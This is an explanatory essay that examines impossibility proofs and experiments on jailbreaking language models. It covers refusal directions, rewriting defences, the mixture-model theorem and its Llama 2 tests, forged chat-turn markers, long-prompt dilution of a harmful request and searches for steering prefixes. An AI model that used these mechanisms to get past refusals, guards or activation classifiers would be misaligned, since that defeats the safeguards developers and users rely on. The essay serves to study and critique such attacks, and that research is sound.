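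The formula requires the chance for one particular prompt, but OpenAI's figure of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra is the share of requests refused across a set of jailbreak tests. That average is compatible with repeated tries helping an attacker a lot or not at all. If each request had an 8.5% chance of getting through on every try, 59% of them would get through within ten tries. If the model always answered the same 8.5% of requests and never answered the others, only 8.5% would get through however often the attacker tried.

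Jordan's data include cases of both sorts. Jordan sampled four new replies for each of about 4,500 model-prompt pairs in which the model had previously refused, none of them from the most harmful test sets. In at least 399 pairs, the new replies included both refusals and non-refusals. Four samples are too few to detect small chances of an answer, since a prompt with a 1% chance of being answered would get an answer in only about 4% of such tests.

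Repeating a prompt helps an attacker less against a guard that checks only the prompt and always classifies it the same way. The attacker must then reword it, and each new wording has its own chance of success.

### Partial answers

Many replies neither refuse nor fully comply. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models tended to hedge but help when a prompt concerned the riskiest proteins, and a score that records only refusal or compliance has no category for such replies. Anthropic describes a similar pattern in Fable 5.1. When asked for a drug dose to inject, the model declined to name one but explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's graders mark such replies strictly, and many of the replies they flagged as harmful also discouraged drug use.

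Counting partial answers as compliance raises the rate of harmful help, while counting them as refusals raises the rate of over-refusal, because harmless users also receive them. This choice matters more with safe completions, the general answers that OpenAI trains its models to give when details would be dangerous. A student who wants to understand a reaction may be satisfied with such an answer, but a chemist who needs the exact procedure has in effect been refused.

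One can keep the two-way theory by scoring each prompt for the expected harm of its reply and choosing a threshold. The error region depends on the threshold, and a stricter grader makes it larger. This choice barely affects the geometric distances, since an elevenfold change in the error rate shifts them only from 118 to 126 substitutions. For the attacker, though, whether the reply gives a general explanation or a working procedure may determine whether it is useful.

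Another of Jordan's experiments suggests that models often refuse based on the kind of output requested rather than the topic. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests to explain the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. These answers are not jailbreaks, because a request for an explanation is a different request. The distinction between usable content and explanation is not sharp, however. Two models from different companies used it to sort 399 borderline cases and agreed on only 75.9% of them.

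### Refusal inside the model

While a language model processes a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern in these numbers that can be present in varying degrees. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in openly available chat models. Removing it from the activations stops the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones.

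Later research complicates this account. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) cites studies that link refusal to several directions or to sparse features, patterns of which only a few are active at a time. Jordan cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models encode refusal separately from the harmfulness of a request.

If recognizing harm and refusing are separate processes, a model can recognize a request as harmful and answer it anyway. This would explain why rewording a refused request can get an answer, which the geometric theorems cannot explain. In a well-trained model, refusal would depend only on the request's harmful meaning. Chen and colleagues use the term "refusal-escape directions" for changes to the input that keep this meaning but move the model towards answering.

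Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that successful jailbreaks work by suppressing the signals associated with refusal and by shifting harmful prompts towards the region of activations where harmless prompts lie. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations to detect cyber abuse. Such a classifier could still catch an attack that only suppresses refusal, because the evidence of harm remains in the activations, but an attack that makes the prompt look harmless inside the model could evade the classifier too.

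## Impossibility proofs that treat prompts as continuous

A language model first replaces each token of a prompt with its embedding, a list of numbers. Embeddings can change by arbitrarily small amounts, although tokens cannot. Several recent proofs use this property to treat prompts or responses as points in a continuous space and derive limits on what a defence can achieve there. Unlike the product-distribution formula, these proofs don't require independent tokens. However, their conclusions matter for prompts only if they still hold for strings of tokens.

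### A rewriter in front of the model

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study defences that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. A rewriter $D$ turns each prompt $x$ into another prompt, $D(x)$. A score $f(x)$ measures how harmful the model's behaviour on $x$ is. Prompts with a score below a threshold $\tau$ are safe, and prompts with a score above it are unsafe. The defender wants the rewriter to be

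- continuous, so that similar prompts have similar rewrites;
- utility-preserving, so that $D(x) = x$ for every safe prompt;
- complete, so that $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for every prompt.

No rewriter can have all of these properties if $f$ is continuous, some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and the space of prompts is connected (not split into separate pieces). Under these conditions, a continuous, utility-preserving rewriter must leave unchanged some prompt $z$ whose score is exactly $\tau$.

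1. If a sequence of prompts approaches a limit and $D$ leaves each of them unchanged, then by continuity it also leaves the limit unchanged.
2. $D$ leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so it also leaves every limit of safe prompts unchanged.
3. At least one such limit is not itself safe. Otherwise the safe set would be closed, meaning that it contains all its limits. It is also open, because a small enough change to a safe prompt keeps the score below $\tau$. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both closed and open, and the safe set is neither.
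4. Let $z$ be a limit of safe prompts that is not safe. Its score cannot exceed $\tau$, because it is a limit of scores below $\tau$, and it cannot be less than $\tau$, because $z$ is not safe. So $f(z) = \tau$ and $D(z) = z$.

Bhatt and colleagues checked their theory in the proof-checking language Lean, so any doubts concern its premises and what it means for real systems.

The failure that the theorem guarantees can be small, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with $f(x) = x$ and $\tau = 0.5$. The rewriter $D(x) = \min(x, 0.5)$ is continuous, leaves safe prompts alone and lowers every unsafe prompt to the threshold. It is incomplete only because some of its outputs score exactly 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that if behaviour at the threshold is benign, their theorem is "true but harmless". A developer can aim to make that behaviour benign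 by setting $\tau$ a little below the level at which real harm begins.

A rewriter can also avoid the impossibility result by altering a few safe prompts. For example, $D(x) = \min(x, 0.49)$ is continuous and complete, and the only safe prompts it changes are those between 0.49 and 0.5. If few harmless prompts score that close to the threshold, $D$ easily meets a usefulness condition that tolerates a small rate of over-refusal. Bhatt and colleagues also prove that if a rewriter may change the score of a safe prompt by up to $\varepsilon$, some prompt still scores at least $\tau - \varepsilon$ after rewriting. For $D$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the highest score after rewriting is 0.49, which equals this bound.

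### When something unsafe must remain

A stronger theorem gives a condition under which some prompts stay strictly above the threshold. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which $D$ can stretch the distance between two prompts. Let $\ell$ be the fastest rate at which the score changes between a prompt and its rewrite:

$$\ell = \sup_{x \neq D(x)} \frac{|f(D(x)) - f(x)|}{d(D(x), x)}.$$

Since $D$ leaves $z$ where it is, $D(x)$ is at most $K\,d(x,z)$ from $z$, and the rewriter moves $x$ by at most $(K+1)\,d(x,z)$. Therefore

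$$f(D(x)) \ge f(x) - \ell(K+1)\,d(x,z).$$

Suppose that the score rises from $z$ in some direction at a rate $G$. If

$$G > \ell(K+1),$$

then prompts just beyond $z$ in that direction remain unsafe after rewriting, and they fill a region of positive volume.

The condition depends on the rewriter as well as on the model. $G$, $K$ and $\ell$ are all 1 for the rewriter that caps scores at 0.5, so the condition fails. It also fails whenever the rewriter moves some prompt along the steepest slope of the score, because $\ell$ is then at least as large as $G$. The theorem therefore applies mainly to rewriters that move prompts in directions that hardly affect the score.

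Bhatt and colleagues compared the theory with harm scores for three models, mapped over a grid whose axes are how indirectly a prompt asks for unsafe content and how strongly it invokes authority. Llama-3-8B had a mean score of 0.93, and 93.9% of its mapped area counted as vulnerable. The figures for GPT-OSS-20B were 0.73 and 64.3%. GPT-5-Mini never scored above the threshold of 0.50, so the theorems do not apply to it.

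The estimates for Llama are $G \approx 5$ and $\ell \approx 1$, with $K$ set to 1, which satisfies the steepness condition because 5 is greater than 2. These figures assume a hypothetical rewriter that sends every prompt to the nearest safe one. By definition, such a rewriter leaves nothing above the threshold. If it is continuous, the steepness condition cannot hold for it, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong.

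They also ran new tests on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, filling 82 grid cells, of which 66 were unsafe and 10 lay on the boundary. With no rewriting, the theorem's prediction that the 66 unsafe cells would stay unsafe was trivially true. A more demanding test used a smooth rewriter that moved prompts at 89.5° to the direction in which the score falls fastest. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. However, this rewriter displaced all 82 cells, including the few safe ones, so it was not utility-preserving. A defender would also have no reason to move prompts almost perpendicular to the direction that lowers the score fastest.

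Rewriters that could jump discontinuously did much better on the same grid. When they could move a prompt by one grid step, 55 unsafe cells remained. That number fell to 29 with three steps, 3 with five, and zero with eight.

### From embeddings back to tokens

To apply their theorems to real prompts, Bhatt and colleagues use the Tietze extension theorem from topology, which implies that the scores of any finite set of prompts can be extended to a continuous score over the whole space. If at least one prompt is safe and another unsafe, every such extension has a boundary point that the rewriter must leave unchanged.

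But that point may not correspond to a prompt. Suppose "How can I kill a process?" scores 0.1 and "How can I kill a person?" scores 0.9. The score passes 0.5 somewhere on the line between their embeddings, but that point generally won't match any token, so nobody can type it into a chatbot.

The premises fail for the strings themselves. Two different strings of the same length differ in at least one whole token, so no string is the limit of a sequence of others. Every rule for rewriting strings is therefore continuous, and the space of strings is not connected. To show that their theorem needs connectedness, Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a discrete space with two points, one safe and one unsafe, where a rewriter can send both to the safe point.

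A perfect defence of real prompts is even compatible with the continuous theorem. If finitely many prompts lie in a Euclidean space and none scores exactly $\tau$, a rewriting rule can leave every safe point and every limit of safe points unchanged and send each unsafe prompt to a safe one. By the Tietze extension theorem, this rule extends to a continuous rewriter on the whole space. The rewriter leaves the boundary points unchanged, as it must, but it makes every real prompt safe. The theorem about steep slopes doesn't rule this out, because a region of positive volume may contain none of the finitely many prompts.

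Anyone running an open model on their own computer can feed it embeddings that match no token, but they can also simply remove the rewriter.

Bhatt and colleagues also prove a theorem for finite sets without assuming continuity. If a rewriter $D$ is complete and leaves safe prompts unchanged, it must send two different prompts to the same one. If $u$ is an unsafe prompt, then $D(u)$ is safe, so $D$ leaves it unchanged and sends both $u$ and $D(u)$ to $D(u)$.

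This loss of information is harmless. A rewriter might turn "How can I kill a person?" into "Explain that you cannot help with this request." A user who types either sentence then gets the same response. Ordinary refusals also give many different requests the same reply. Bhatt and colleagues describe the loss of information as the way the defence works, not as a failure. A program that records attacks must therefore read the prompt before the rewriter does.

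They also list defences that their theorems do not cover, including safety training, changes to the model's architecture, blocklists and other discontinuous filters, checks on outputs, combinations of several defences, human review and systems that may reject a prompt. Refusing models and guards reject prompts, so the trilemma leaves out most of the defences discussed so far.

### An attacker who moves the output

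*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) instead applies continuity to the probabilities of the model's responses. These can change by tiny amounts, so the argument does not depend on there being points between prompts. The paper divides a prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query.

For a given harmful concept, suppose the model chooses among $n$ possible replies, of which $n_h$ are harmful. Its output is a list of $n$ probabilities that add up to 1, and the set of all such lists is called a simplex. The output lies in the harmful zone if the harmful replies have a total probability of at least $p$. Su and colleagues assume that the attacker can move the output up to a distance of $\epsilon$ towards this zone. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities,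 the attacker can shift up to $\epsilon/2$ of the probability from safe replies to harmful ones. The attack therefore succeeds whenever the harmful replies already have a total probability of at least $p - \epsilon/2$.

The proof then measures volumes, as on the sphere. For a point drawn evenly from the simplex, the chance of being in the harmful zone is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n_h-1} \binom{n-1}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-1-j}.$$

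Suppose there are 1,001 replies, 100 of them harmful, and $p = 0.15$. The harmful zone then covers only about one millionth of the simplex. Adding all points within $\epsilon = 0.1$ of the zone raises the coverage to nearly half, and $\epsilon = 0.14$ raises it to about 99%. This happens because points drawn uniformly from the simplex almost always have a harmful share close to 10%, so moving the zone's border slightly brings in nearly all of them.

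The theorem puts the probability of a successful jailbreak at no less than

$$1 - \gamma_s\,(1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon)).$$

The term $1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon)$ is an upper bound on the volume outside the attacker's reach, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The factor $\gamma_s$ compares the peak density in that region of the models that training might produce with the density they would have if spread evenly. The probability is over possible trained models, with the concept and the direct prompt fixed.

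A high enough peak density makes the bound uninformative, as it did for images. In the example with 1,001 replies, suppose that training always produces a model with a harmful share below 0.1%. Output distributions with so small a harmful share occupy about $3 \times 10^{-161}$ of the simplex, so the density there must be more than $10^{160}$ times that of an even spread, which puts the bound far below zero. Su and colleagues say that their result holds as long as the trained models are not concentrated in an extremely safe area, but the purpose of safety training is to concentrate them there.

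The assumption about the attacker is an even bigger problem. An attacker on an image classifier can change the pixels directly, but a jailbreaker cannot set the model's output probabilities. He can only try different wordings, and whether any of them raises the harmful share from 10% to 15% is the question at issue. If a guard gives the same refusal to every wording of a request, rewording does not change the output. So the theorem shows that a model close to the harmful zone is easy to push into it if rewording can shift the output probabilities, but it does not show that rewording must be able to shift them.

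Su and colleagues also used their analysis to improve training. Developers normally penalise a model for drifting too far from its earlier version. For harmful prompts, Su and colleagues instead penalised drift from the earlier version's response to the same prompt with a safety instruction in front. This reduced the average attack success rate from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on AdvBench, another such collection. The helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The changes are modest, but they show that an attacker's chances depend on how the model was trained as well as on the geometry of the simplex.

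### Refusal-escape directions and open sets

Chen and colleagues define refusal-escape directions in embedding space. They start from a signal that measures how strongly the model tends to answer, and find the direction in which it rises fastest. They then remove the part of that direction that changes the prompt's harmful meaning, at least to a first approximation, and what remains is a refusal-escape direction.

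A toy model describes a prompt with two numbers, its harmfulness $h$ and some feature $w$ of its wording. Suppose the signal for answering is $-3h + 0.2w$, which rises fastest in the direction $(-3, 0.2)$. Removing the part along $h$ leaves $(0, 0.2)$, so an attacker can push the model towards answering by increasing $w$ without making the request any less harmful.

Chen and colleagues ask whether training could remove these directions completely. Certain fixed parts of the network, such as the steps that rescale activations, generally contribute to them. The attention and feed-forward layers, which do most of the network's flexible computation, would have to cancel those contributions. To do so, they must follow a particular function, $\mathcal{E}_h$, throughout a region of harmful inputs. To keep the model useful, they must also follow a function $\mathcal{E}_b$ throughout a region of harmless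 inputs. They prove that if the two functions differ, no setting of the model's parameters can meet both requirements exactly.

The proof uses a property of real-analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point. If two such functions agree on any open set, they agree on the entire connected region around it. So if the layers follow $\mathcal{E}_h$ exactly on the harmful region, they must also follow it on the harmless region, where they should follow $\mathcal{E}_b$.

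Token strings are isolated points in the space of embeddings and do not form an open set. A real-analytic function can be zero at isolated points without being zero everywhere. For example, $(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ is zero at 1, 2 and 3 but not in between. There are only finitely many prompts of any given length, and a polynomial, which is real-analytic, can take any chosen values at finitely many points. The proof therefore does not rule out a model that has no refusal-escape directions at any real harmful prompt and still behaves as desired on every real harmless one. This argument does not show whether training could produce such a model.

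Even on open sets, the theorem rules out only exact removal. For example, the function $1/(1+e^{-100x})$ is real-analytic, but it is below $10^{-21}$ for all $x$ up to $-0.5$ and within $10^{-21}$ of 1 from $0.5$ onwards. Chen and colleagues accept that weakening the directions enough may suffice in practice, and say they have not proved that $\mathcal{E}_h$ and $\mathcal{E}_b$ differ in every actual model. For networks that send tokens through different sub-networks, their argument applies only within a region where the route stays the same.

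Chen and colleagues tested five open models against five attack methods, with 100 pairs of prompts for each combination. Each pair consisted of a request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. The researchers moved in a straight line from the embeddings of the first prompt to those of the second, and a separate model judged the responses along the way. In many cases the jailbreak succeeded within the first 5% of the path. Points that early on the path generally match no token string, so refusal seems to be more fragile in the continuous space than in the prompts that users can type.

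Nearly all of the local shift towards answering ran along the refusal-escape directions, but the set-up made this likely. Chen and colleagues used a single direction to represent everything that changes a prompt's meaning, in a space with many thousands of dimensions, so almost any movement counted as preserving the meaning. They leave comparisons with failed jailbreaks and harmless rewordings to future work.

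### A continuity theorem for strings

One form of continuity does hold for strings, because it concerns the share of tokens that change. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, proved it for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most language models. Let $T(x)$ be the model's distribution over the next token after a string $x$. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that, for any two strings $x$ and $x'$ of the same length $n$ with the same last token,

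$$\text{if } \frac{d_H(x, x')}{n} \le \delta, \quad\text{then}\quad \|T(x) - T(x')\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $d_H$ is Hamming distance, and the double bars stand for the largest difference in the probability of any single token. The value of $\delta$ depends on the model and on $\varepsilon$ but not on $n$.

At each position, an attention layer takes a weighted average of information from that position and all earlier ones. If all the model's internal quantities are bounded, every weight lies between two positive constants, $c$ and $C$. When a small share $\delta$ of the tokens changes, the changed positions hold at most a share $\delta C/c$ of the total weight at the last position, so the average there can move only slightly. The last token must stay the same because it also enters the calculation directly, outside the average.

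With several layers, the proof must also track the other positions. Near the start of the string, each average covers only a few tokens, so changing one can have a large effect. Pasten and colleagues show that such positions make up a small share of a long string, so the next layer's averaging makes their effect small.

The theorem requires the numbers that encode each token's position to stay bounded, as they do in the widely used rotary encoding. It does not cover a variant of attention that sharpens its weights as the string gets longer. It allows a fixed number of reasoning steps before the answer, but not a number that grows with the length of the prompt.

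It gives no numerical value for $\delta$, which could be extremely small. Attention weights are exponentials of scores. If scores can differ by 20, $C/c$ is $e^{20}$, about 500 million, so one token among 100,000 can receive 99.98% of the weight. This is why a model can find a single relevant sentence in a book-length prompt, even though its sensitivity must eventually fade as prompts grow.

Tests by Pasten and colleagues suggest that the effect can matter at ordinary prompt lengths, at least in models of the time. They gave models a string of 190 zeros to continue and changed some of the zeros to ones. With one change, every model still predicted a zero. They also wrote 100 pairs of Python functions that differed by a single token, which gave one function in each pair a syntax error. Llama-3-8B responded differently to the two functions in only 21% of pairs, and Microsoft's phi-4 in none.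 On the same task, OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini did much better but still failed in at least 20% of cases.

### Long prompts and a fixed margin

Combining Pasten and colleagues' theorem with concentration of measure leads to an inference about refusals, which they do not discuss. Suppose prompts are long strings of independent random tokens, apart from a fixed last token. Chat software usually provides such a token by ending every prompt with the same marker to open the model's turn. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the model's reply starts with a particular token, such as "Sorry", and let $m$ be the median of $g$.

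At least half of all prompts have $g(x) \le m$. Because the tokens are independent, all but a share $\eta$ of prompts lie within $\delta n$ substitutions of this half. When $\delta\sqrt{2n}$ is greater than $\sqrt{\ln 2}$, the bounded-differences inequality gives

$$\eta \le \exp\!\left(-\big(\delta\sqrt{2n} - \sqrt{\ln 2}\,\big)^2\right).$$

By continuity, those substitutions change $g$ by at most $\varepsilon$, so $g(x) \le m + \varepsilon$ for all but a share $\eta$ of prompts. The same argument in the other direction gives $g(x) \ge m - \varepsilon$, again with a share $\eta$ of exceptions. So $g$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the constant $m$ on all but a share $2\eta$ of prompts. If $\delta$ were 0.01 and prompts were 100,000 tokens long, fewer than four in a million would be exceptions.

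Such a model is very stable on these prompts, but it cannot distinguish well between them. Suppose it should give "Sorry" a probability of at least 0.6 on harmful prompts and at most 0.4 on harmless ones, and that each class makes up at least 1% of prompts. With $\varepsilon$ below 0.1, the model cannot do this once the prompts are long enough. It could still separate the classes by a margin that shrinks with length, but a small difference in probability is of little use when the program picks tokens at random.

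Stability also doesn't prevent the nearby errors that the product-distribution formula guarantees, because substituting tokens can change a prompt's true label while barely changing the model's output.

Tokens in real prompts are not independent, and harmful and harmless prompts may differ in a large share of their tokens. But the continuity theorem also has a consequence that requires no assumption about the distribution of prompts. If a harmful request replaces 20 tokens of a long harmless document and leaves the last token unchanged, the probability of any given first token in the reply changes by at most $\varepsilon$ once the document has more than $20/\delta$ tokens. The same reasoning covers any fixed number of reply tokens, with a smaller $\delta$. A model of this kind therefore cannot reliably answer the harmless version and reliably refuse the harmful one at every document length.

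This limit does apply to token strings, but developers can get around it by capping the length of prompts or letting the model reason for longer about longer ones. They can also add a guard that reads the document in 1,000-token pieces, so that a 20-token request makes up 2% of a piece however long the document is.

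## Whether some prompt can draw out any behaviour

An attacker who can choose any prompt needs only one that works. Several researchers have tried to prove that such a prompt exists for every behaviour that training has not completely removed. Their proofs do not rely on concentration of measure or on assumptions about which prompts are common.

### A mixture of two parts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. Let $P$ be the model's distribution over whole texts, sentence by sentence. Then

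$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+,$$

where $P_-$ is the ill-behaved part and $\alpha$ is its weight before any prompt. The idea comes from the training data. Internet text has many kinds of author, and a good predictor has to work out which kind it is continuing.

Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score from $-1$ (very bad) to $+1$ (very good). The model's behaviour after a prompt is the expected score of its next sentence. A prompt $s$ shifts the odds between the two parts by Bayes' rule:

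$$\text{odds of } P_- \text{ after } s = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Therefore, if a prompt is much more likely under the ill-behaved part than under the rest of the model, the model continues it as the ill-behaved part would. The theorem has two further conditions.

- After every possible prompt, the expected score of $P_-$ is at most some negative number $\gamma$.
- In text sampled from $P_-$, each new sentence adds more than $\beta$ nats of evidence on average, however long the text already is. One nat multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.72.

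The proof is short. Over all texts of $n$ sentences sampled from $P_-$, the average total evidence is more than $\beta n$ nats, so at least one text provides that much. Used as a prompt, it multiplies the odds by more than $e^{\beta n}$, which eventually outweighs any fixed $\alpha$. To bring the expected score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

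sentences is enough.

Suppose that $\alpha$ is one in a million and each sentence supplies one nat. The odds become even after $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$ sentences, so 14 sentences make the ill-behaved part slightly more likely than not. After 19 sentences, its weight is above 99%. If better training cut $\alpha$ to one in a trillion, the attacker would need only 14 more sentences.

Other common defences also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but do not prevent the attack. If the developer samples $N$ replies and shows only the best one, the required length grows by $(\ln N)/\beta$, which is seven sentences for a thousand replies in the example. Safety instructions placed before the user's text increase the required length roughly in proportion to their own. In a conversation, each refusal is added to the text and counts as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the attacker has to write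 more to offset it.

Su and colleagues assume that rewording a prompt can move a model's output by a certain distance. Wolf and colleagues derive that movement from the mixture, so their result depends on whether real models are mixtures of this kind.

### Shah's objection

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah criticised an early version of the paper in an online discussion. He withdrew an initial counterexample after realising that he had misread a condition, but still objected that the assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. The theorem assumes that bad output is always possible and that one can always supply evidence for it, and concludes that enough evidence makes bad output probable.

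Another participant thought the theorem's conclusion came mostly from assuming that the model is a mixture. A model that ignores its prompt and writes a bad sentence with a fixed small probability can misbehave after any prompt, and its good and bad sentences are easy to tell apart, but no prompt makes bad ones more likely. The theorem does not apply to this model because no part of the model always misbehaves.

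The revised paper weakens one of the assumptions Shah objected to, so that evidence has to accumulate only on average, over text sampled from $P_-$. It keeps the other assumption, that $P_-$ must score at most $\gamma$ after every prompt, even one full of good behaviour, so Shah's objection still applies. Anyone who grants that a model contains a persistently bad part, with positive weight and a recognisable style, has already granted most of what a jailbreak requires. The theorem adds a bound on how long the prompt must be, and this length is small because it depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$.

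### The experiments on Llama 2

Nobody can extract the parts of a mixture from a trained model, so Wolf and colleagues built a stand-in for $P_-$. They fine-tuned a copy of the 2023 model Llama 2 13B Chat on statements that express the bad side of a trait such as agreeableness. They then prompted the original model with text sampled from the copy.

The original began to write like the copy after about three sentences. A default safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence. From these and similar measurements, the researchers estimated $\beta$ at 5 to 20 nats per sentence and $\ln(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30, which puts $\alpha$ between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. For the version of the model without safety training, $\beta$ was about one-fifth as large. The researchers conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, which would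 make it easier to draw out with a prompt.

The attack's success depended on the format of the prompts. The successful version separated the statements with the markers that Llama 2's chat format puts around a user's turn. When Wolf and colleagues used full stops and line breaks instead, the chat model resisted the attack, and they used the model as their example of a well-behaved distribution. Its predictions continued to differ from those of the bad copy by about 20 nats per sentence.

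That second result is evidence against the mixture, at least for this stand-in. If the chat model contained the bad copy with weight $\alpha$, it would give every text at least $\alpha$ times the probability that the copy gives it, so the total evidence could never exceed $\ln(1/\alpha)$. Three sentences at 20 nats each add up to 60, so $\alpha$ would have to be below $10^{-26}$, far smaller than the estimates from the successful attack. The contrast also suggests that the successful attack worked partly because of forged turn markers, which a company can strip from user input.

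The traits were matters of opinion and manner, such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. Showing that a model will adopt a rude voice does not show that it will give weapon instructions. To elicit those instructions, the theorem's method requires a prompt sampled from a source that already writes them, and the attacker may not have such a source.

### Whether a trained model is a fixed mixture

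Any distribution can be split into two parts in countless ways, so the important question is whether one part stays bad after every prompt. As evidence for such a split, Wolf and colleagues show that the model's internal representations of good and bad statements form separate clusters. A simple classifier told them apart with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 traits. But a model must recognise bad text to refuse it, so a model well trained to refuse could produce this result as easily as a mixture could.

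The case for a mixture is strongest before safety training, when the model's only task is to continue documents from many sources. Safety training then rewards particular replies, and the resulting model need not be a mixture of the same components with new weights. For example, a model can learn to treat a long run of hateful sentences as a sign of an attack and refuse more firmly as the run gets longer.

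A fixed mixture also updates on its prompt exactly according to Bayes' rule. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether language models do this when they learn from examples in a prompt. They used data whose order carries no information. A Bayesian learner's predictions should not change, on average, when it extends such data with its own samples, which is called the martingale property. The researchers found violations of this property in three experiments. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning predicts.

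This weakens the intuition behind the theorem, that a language model infers from its prompt which character is speaking and continues accordingly. It does not refute the theorem itself, because $P_-$ and $P_+$ may be any distributions over text, including ones in which order matters.

### Whether evidence keeps accumulating

The condition on $\beta$ requires each further bad sentence to be informative even after hundreds of others. Wolf and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the evidence per sentence declines, as long as the evidence from the $k$th bad sentence falls no faster than $\beta/k^\eta$ for some $\eta$ below 1. The length of the attack depends heavily on how fast the evidence declines. The table assumes that $\alpha$ is one in a million and that the first sentence provides one nat of evidence.

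| Evidence in the $k$-th sentence | Sentences needed for even odds |
|---|---|
| 1 nat | 14 |
| $1/\sqrt{k}$ nats | 58 |
| $1/k$ nats | about 560,000 |
| $1/k^2$ nats | no number is enough |

In the last row, the total never exceeds 1.65 nats, so the weight of the ill-behaved part never rises above about five in a million.

Chat models may well be near the bottom of this table for text that a user writes. The prompt marks which words come from the user and which from the model, so a well-behaved part that allows for hostile users will not assign a low probability to hostile text in a user's turn. If it gives such text the same probability as the ill-behaved part does, the ratio $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$ is 1 and the prompt provides no evidence about how the model will reply. Hostile text that appears to come from the model does provide evidence, because a well-behaved part would hardly ever have written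 it. This would explain why the turn markers mattered in the experiment, and it gives developers a reason to prevent users from writing the model's side of a conversation.

### Zero weight and finite context

Because of the softmax, training can hardly reduce the probability of any text to exactly zero. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) analyses the limits that follow when training preserves support, so that every output that was possible before training remains possible afterwards.

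But $\alpha$ can be zero even if every bad sentence has positive probability. Suppose $P_-$ writes only bad sentences. Since $P$ gives every event at least $\alpha$ times the probability that $P_-$ gives it, the model must have a probability of at least $\alpha$ of writing $n$ bad sentences in a row, for every $n$. If each sentence from the model that ignores its prompt is bad with probability one in a million, independently of the rest, then $n$ bad sentences in a row have probability $10^{-6n}$, which falls below any positive $\alpha$ as $n$ grows. So $\alpha$ is zero for this model, although it can write every possible text.

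A real model can read and write only a limited amount of text, called its context. Wolf and colleagues note that their definitions also work with a finite context, but the theorem can then become empty. If the context holds $N$ sentences, $P_-$ can be the prompt-ignoring model restricted to texts in which all $N$ sentences are bad. Its weight is $10^{-6N}$, which is positive, and each bad sentence adds $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$ nats of evidence for it. The odds reach one to one only when the prompt takes up all $N$ sentences, which leaves no room for a reply. If there is room for one more sentence, the chance that it is bad is still one in a million.

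When the assumptions do hold, the limited context length of current models gives little protection. A prompt of 100,000 tokens contains roughly 5,000 sentences. At one nat per sentence, the well-behaved part would still dominate at the end of that prompt only if $\alpha$ were below about $10^{-2171}$. A much shorter limit on prompts would help. If $\alpha$ were one in a million and prompts had at most ten sentences, the weight of the ill-behaved part could rise to about 2% in the example with exactly one nat per sentence.

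### Which outputs short prompts can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, asked directly which outputs some prompt can produce, setting aside good and bad parts. They took the concept of a reachable set from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system with an input signal. The reachable set for a given text contains every output that the model will produce when some prompt of at most $k$ tokens comes before that text. They removed randomness by always taking the most probable token, and looked only at the first output token.

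"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prefixes that would make a model continue each passage with the token that really came next. It tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, none of them trained to refuse. A prefix of at most ten tokens was enough in over 97% of cases. When the target was one of the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn at random from the ranking of the whole vocabulary, it reached only 46% of them with Falcon-7b.

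Among the random targets reached, a token's original rank hardly affected how long the prefix had to be. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prefix of four tokens or fewer. A very low probability after an ordinary prompt therefore does not show that an output is out of reach.

All these figures are lower limits, since a better search might find prefixes that this one missed. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit for a single attention layer. If the fixed text moves the layer's output too far from the target, $k$ added tokens cannot correct the shift. The amount they can correct grows in proportion to $k$, so longer prompts can reach more outputs.

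Controlling one token is much easier than controlling a whole answer, but the first token of a reply can matter a lot. A model that starts with "Sure" is more likely to go on to help than one that starts with "Sorry". *GenCtrl* (2026) presents a later toolkit that estimates reachable sets by random sampling, and it summarises its results by calling controllability "fragile". It urges researchers to establish the limits of control before relying on it, a warning that applies to developers who steer models with prompts as well as to attackers.

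### Every output, if inputs are continuous

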